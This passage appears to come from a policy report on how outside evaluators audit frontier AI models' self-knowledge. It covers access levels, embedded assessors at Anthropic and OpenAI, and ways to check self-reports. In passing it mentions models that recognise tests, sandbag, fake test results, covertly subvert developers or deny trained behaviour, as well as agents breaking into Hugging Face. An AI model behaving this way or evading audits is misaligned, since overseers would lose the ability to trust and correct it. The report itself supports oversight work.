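Charnock and colleagues discuss two main problems for companies, security risks and demands on staff time. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around a model's safeguards. One who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Preventing this takes staff time, and a company may have few people with the right experience.

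Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's approach is to show more to a few evaluators and have them publish their conclusions.

Companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about calibration, though, because nobody can tell from source code how often a model is right when it says it is 90% confident.

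### Three access levels and the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, says that companies that sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The Code says only that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they propose an access level to match each phrase:

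| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | a minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | a significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

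This is their reading and not an official one. It has the odd effect of making "best practice" the lowest level.

The right level of access for testing self-knowledge depends more on the claim being tested than on how capable the model is. AL1 is enough to measure the calibration of even the most powerful model, while checking a tiny model's report of an internal state requires something close to AL3. Charnock and colleagues were writing about dangerous capabilities, where it makes sense to examine stronger models more closely. AEF-1, a standard they also discuss, fits self-knowledge better because it requires enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics under evaluation.

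Auditors at the same level can also have access that differs in important ways. One auditor at AL1 might read all of a model's raw reasoning and another might read none.

Time is a separate part of their scheme. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations last more than 20 working days. A week is plenty of time to ask a few thousand factual questions, but very little to compare a model's forecasts with its success rate on hundreds of long tasks, each run 30 times, especially if the auditor has an ordinary customer's rate limit.

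In their January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest from continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Few self-knowledge audits need the top level, but an auditor who suspects that the provider is serving a specially prepared model would need something like it.

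California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can meet this requirement without giving evaluators any particular level of access, and the law does not address whether a model's stated confidence is accurate.

### Running tests without holding the weights

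Structured access is a compromise in which auditors run internal tests on a model but cannot take the weights. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model can report injected thoughts. The company keeps the model on its own servers and runs the auditor's code there. The auditor receives the replies and a list of which trials had an injection.

The same arrangement works for a probe, which the auditor can train and test on the company's servers. None of the experiments in the earlier sections required researchers to take away a copy of the weights, so this compromise limits the study of self-knowledge very little.

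Casper and colleagues suggest secure research sites and legal agreements as further protection. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, logs of each evaluator's activity, and access only to the information that each evaluator's role requires. Other industries already use such safeguards. To save staff time, a company can also appoint one person to deal with the evaluators.

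If the auditor's questions run on the company's machines, the company can record them and train on them before the next audit. The auditor also has to trust that the servers are running the right model. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, and cryptographic proofs could help with both problems, but Charnock and colleagues say these tools need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves also currently require every party to be online at the same time.

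### Evaluators inside companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has shared early versions of its models with them since GPT-4, according to *Strengthening safety with external testing*. By early 2026, evaluators had more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies decided how much of this information METR could publish.

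In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contends that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It argues that evaluators should work inside companies, with the same access as employees, for three reasons: severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release; many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model; and models can recognize tests.

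Of these, only records of ordinary use bear directly on self-knowledge, because they can help show whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. How a company responds to an incident is important, but it doesn't make the model's account of itself more accurate. Versions from early in training are useful for finding when a false self-description began, but users mainly need to know about the version they are using.

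Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic soon used that right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published a few weeks earlier, had no redactions. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report,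 and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

Two reviews on different subjects don't establish a pattern, but deeper access probably tends to mean more evidence that the public can't see. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states the opposite ideal in its title. Cotra also doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute.

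Calibration is an exception. A company might claim that answers its model gives with 90% confidence are right between 87% and 93% of the time on certain kinds of question. An outsider could refute that claim with evidence that need not include any trade secrets. A company that wanted to make its safety claims easier to audit could start with claims like this.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Later that month the company published its principles for outside assessments. One of them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports, is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

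| Assessor | Subject | What the assessor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | six people on site for four months, with selected models, training checkpoints and records |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | checkpoints to test, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and past transcripts |
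| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs | the chance to analyse models' internals |

None of the four focuses on self-knowledge, although several could study parts of it. Transluce could compare what a model says about its own deception with what the model does in the transcripts. Goodfire comes closest to having the access needed to test internal states, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

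In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, can redact non-public information and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

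The critics mostly compare this with what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

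In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

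The critics have a good case about the promise. For studying self-knowledge, though, the missing Slack messages matter much less than the transcripts and reasoning that some assessors will get. Staff could tell an auditor about a hidden instruction or a known weakness that no prompt would reveal, but they could also put those facts in a document.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo and OpenAI now disagree about what their agreement covers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

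The November announcements describe a wider arrangement than that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas to examine: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI's announcement, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, also says Apollo will assess four claims in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promises access to "selected" models (plural) and training checkpoints.

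That supports Apollo's view of what the parties had announced, but it doesn't settle who is right about the access Apollo is getting. The word "selected" was vague, and the two sides could have agreed to the same text while expecting different things. The dispute is also only days old.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning from Nightingale researchers that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The warning would follow from Meinke's account, because evidence about one part of one model's training cannot establish how models behave in internal use. Apollo does have the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work, which is valuable because readers might otherwise mistake "we found no subversion" for a statement about all of OpenAI's models.

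An auditor of self-knowledge should want the right to choose which behaviour to examine. A finding that the model's description of itself matched its behaviour means little if the company chose the behaviour that the auditor could see.

### What more access would change

Extra access is worth having if it could change the auditor's verdict on a self-report. By that test, the most valuable kind of access varies a great deal with the claim:

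| What the provider could supply | Self-reports it would help to check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version, with its hidden instructions disclosed | all of them | the findings hold only for that version |
| The full reasoning | explanations, forecasts of success, suspected sandbagging | the reasoning may omit what mattered |
| Log-probabilities | confidence in answers given straight away | they add little after long reasoning |
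| Records of real use | descriptions of habits | the auditor needs a reliable way to count the habit |
| Control of the conversation format, or fine-tuning | denials that training may have produced | the auditor may still look for the wrong behaviour |
| Activations, with permission to change them | reports of internal states | researchers dispute what the tests detect |

Auditors don't need any of this access to check stated confidence, because they can grade the model's answers. Log-probabilities would give them a second measure of confidence, which in Gulati and Wunder's tests closed most of the gap between the model's written verdict and a probe. Log-probabilities add much less when a model reasons at length before it answers.

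An evaluator inside the company has the biggest advantage when checking a model's descriptions of its own habits. Suppose a model says that it fakes test results in fewer than one coding task in 10,000. An outsider would need about 30,000 runs without a single fake to support that claim at the usual 95% confidence level, and the model might recognize some of the runs as tests. A company whose staff use the model every day may already have that many transcripts. Access to the weights would help much less, because nobody knows how to work out a rate of misconduct from them.

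If a model learned in training to deny something, its denial is harder to check, and deeper access does not always help. Given the results of *AuditBench*, prefilling and raw-text completion are worth requesting before white-box access. If the auditor suspects a particular behaviour but doesn't know its trigger, fine-tuning of the kind Kane and colleagues used is also worth requesting.

Reports of internal states are the only self-reports that auditors cannot test without white-box access, or a structured version of it. There is also the least agreement about what a positive result means for these reports, so an auditor who has access may still be unable to reach a conclusion.

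### What to ask for first

A company that won't share activations could still make three fairly cheap concessions. The most helpful would be to keep the model version fixed during an audit, because an unannounced update could distort any comparison between what the model says and what it does, and an audit as long as Apollo's could easily run into one. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access after newer versions come out, so that others can repeat the tests and companies can't pick their best results. The company would have to pay to keep an old model running, but a few auditors need far less capacity than the public does.

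Auditors should next ask for the raw reasoning. They can use it to check whether a model had solved a task before "forecasting" success, whether it decided to fail on purpose, and whether its reasoning mentions a hint that its final answer leaves out. It won't help everywhere, since Gema and colleagues' monitor did almost as well without it. Companies have already shared raw reasoning with METR, so sharing it with trusted auditors is possible.

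Log-probabilities come third, mainly because the leading models now reason before they answer. They would still be useful for models with reasoning switched off, and for detecting unannounced updates. They can reveal a model's width, which is a fair reason not to give them to every customer, but a much weaker reason to refuse them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.
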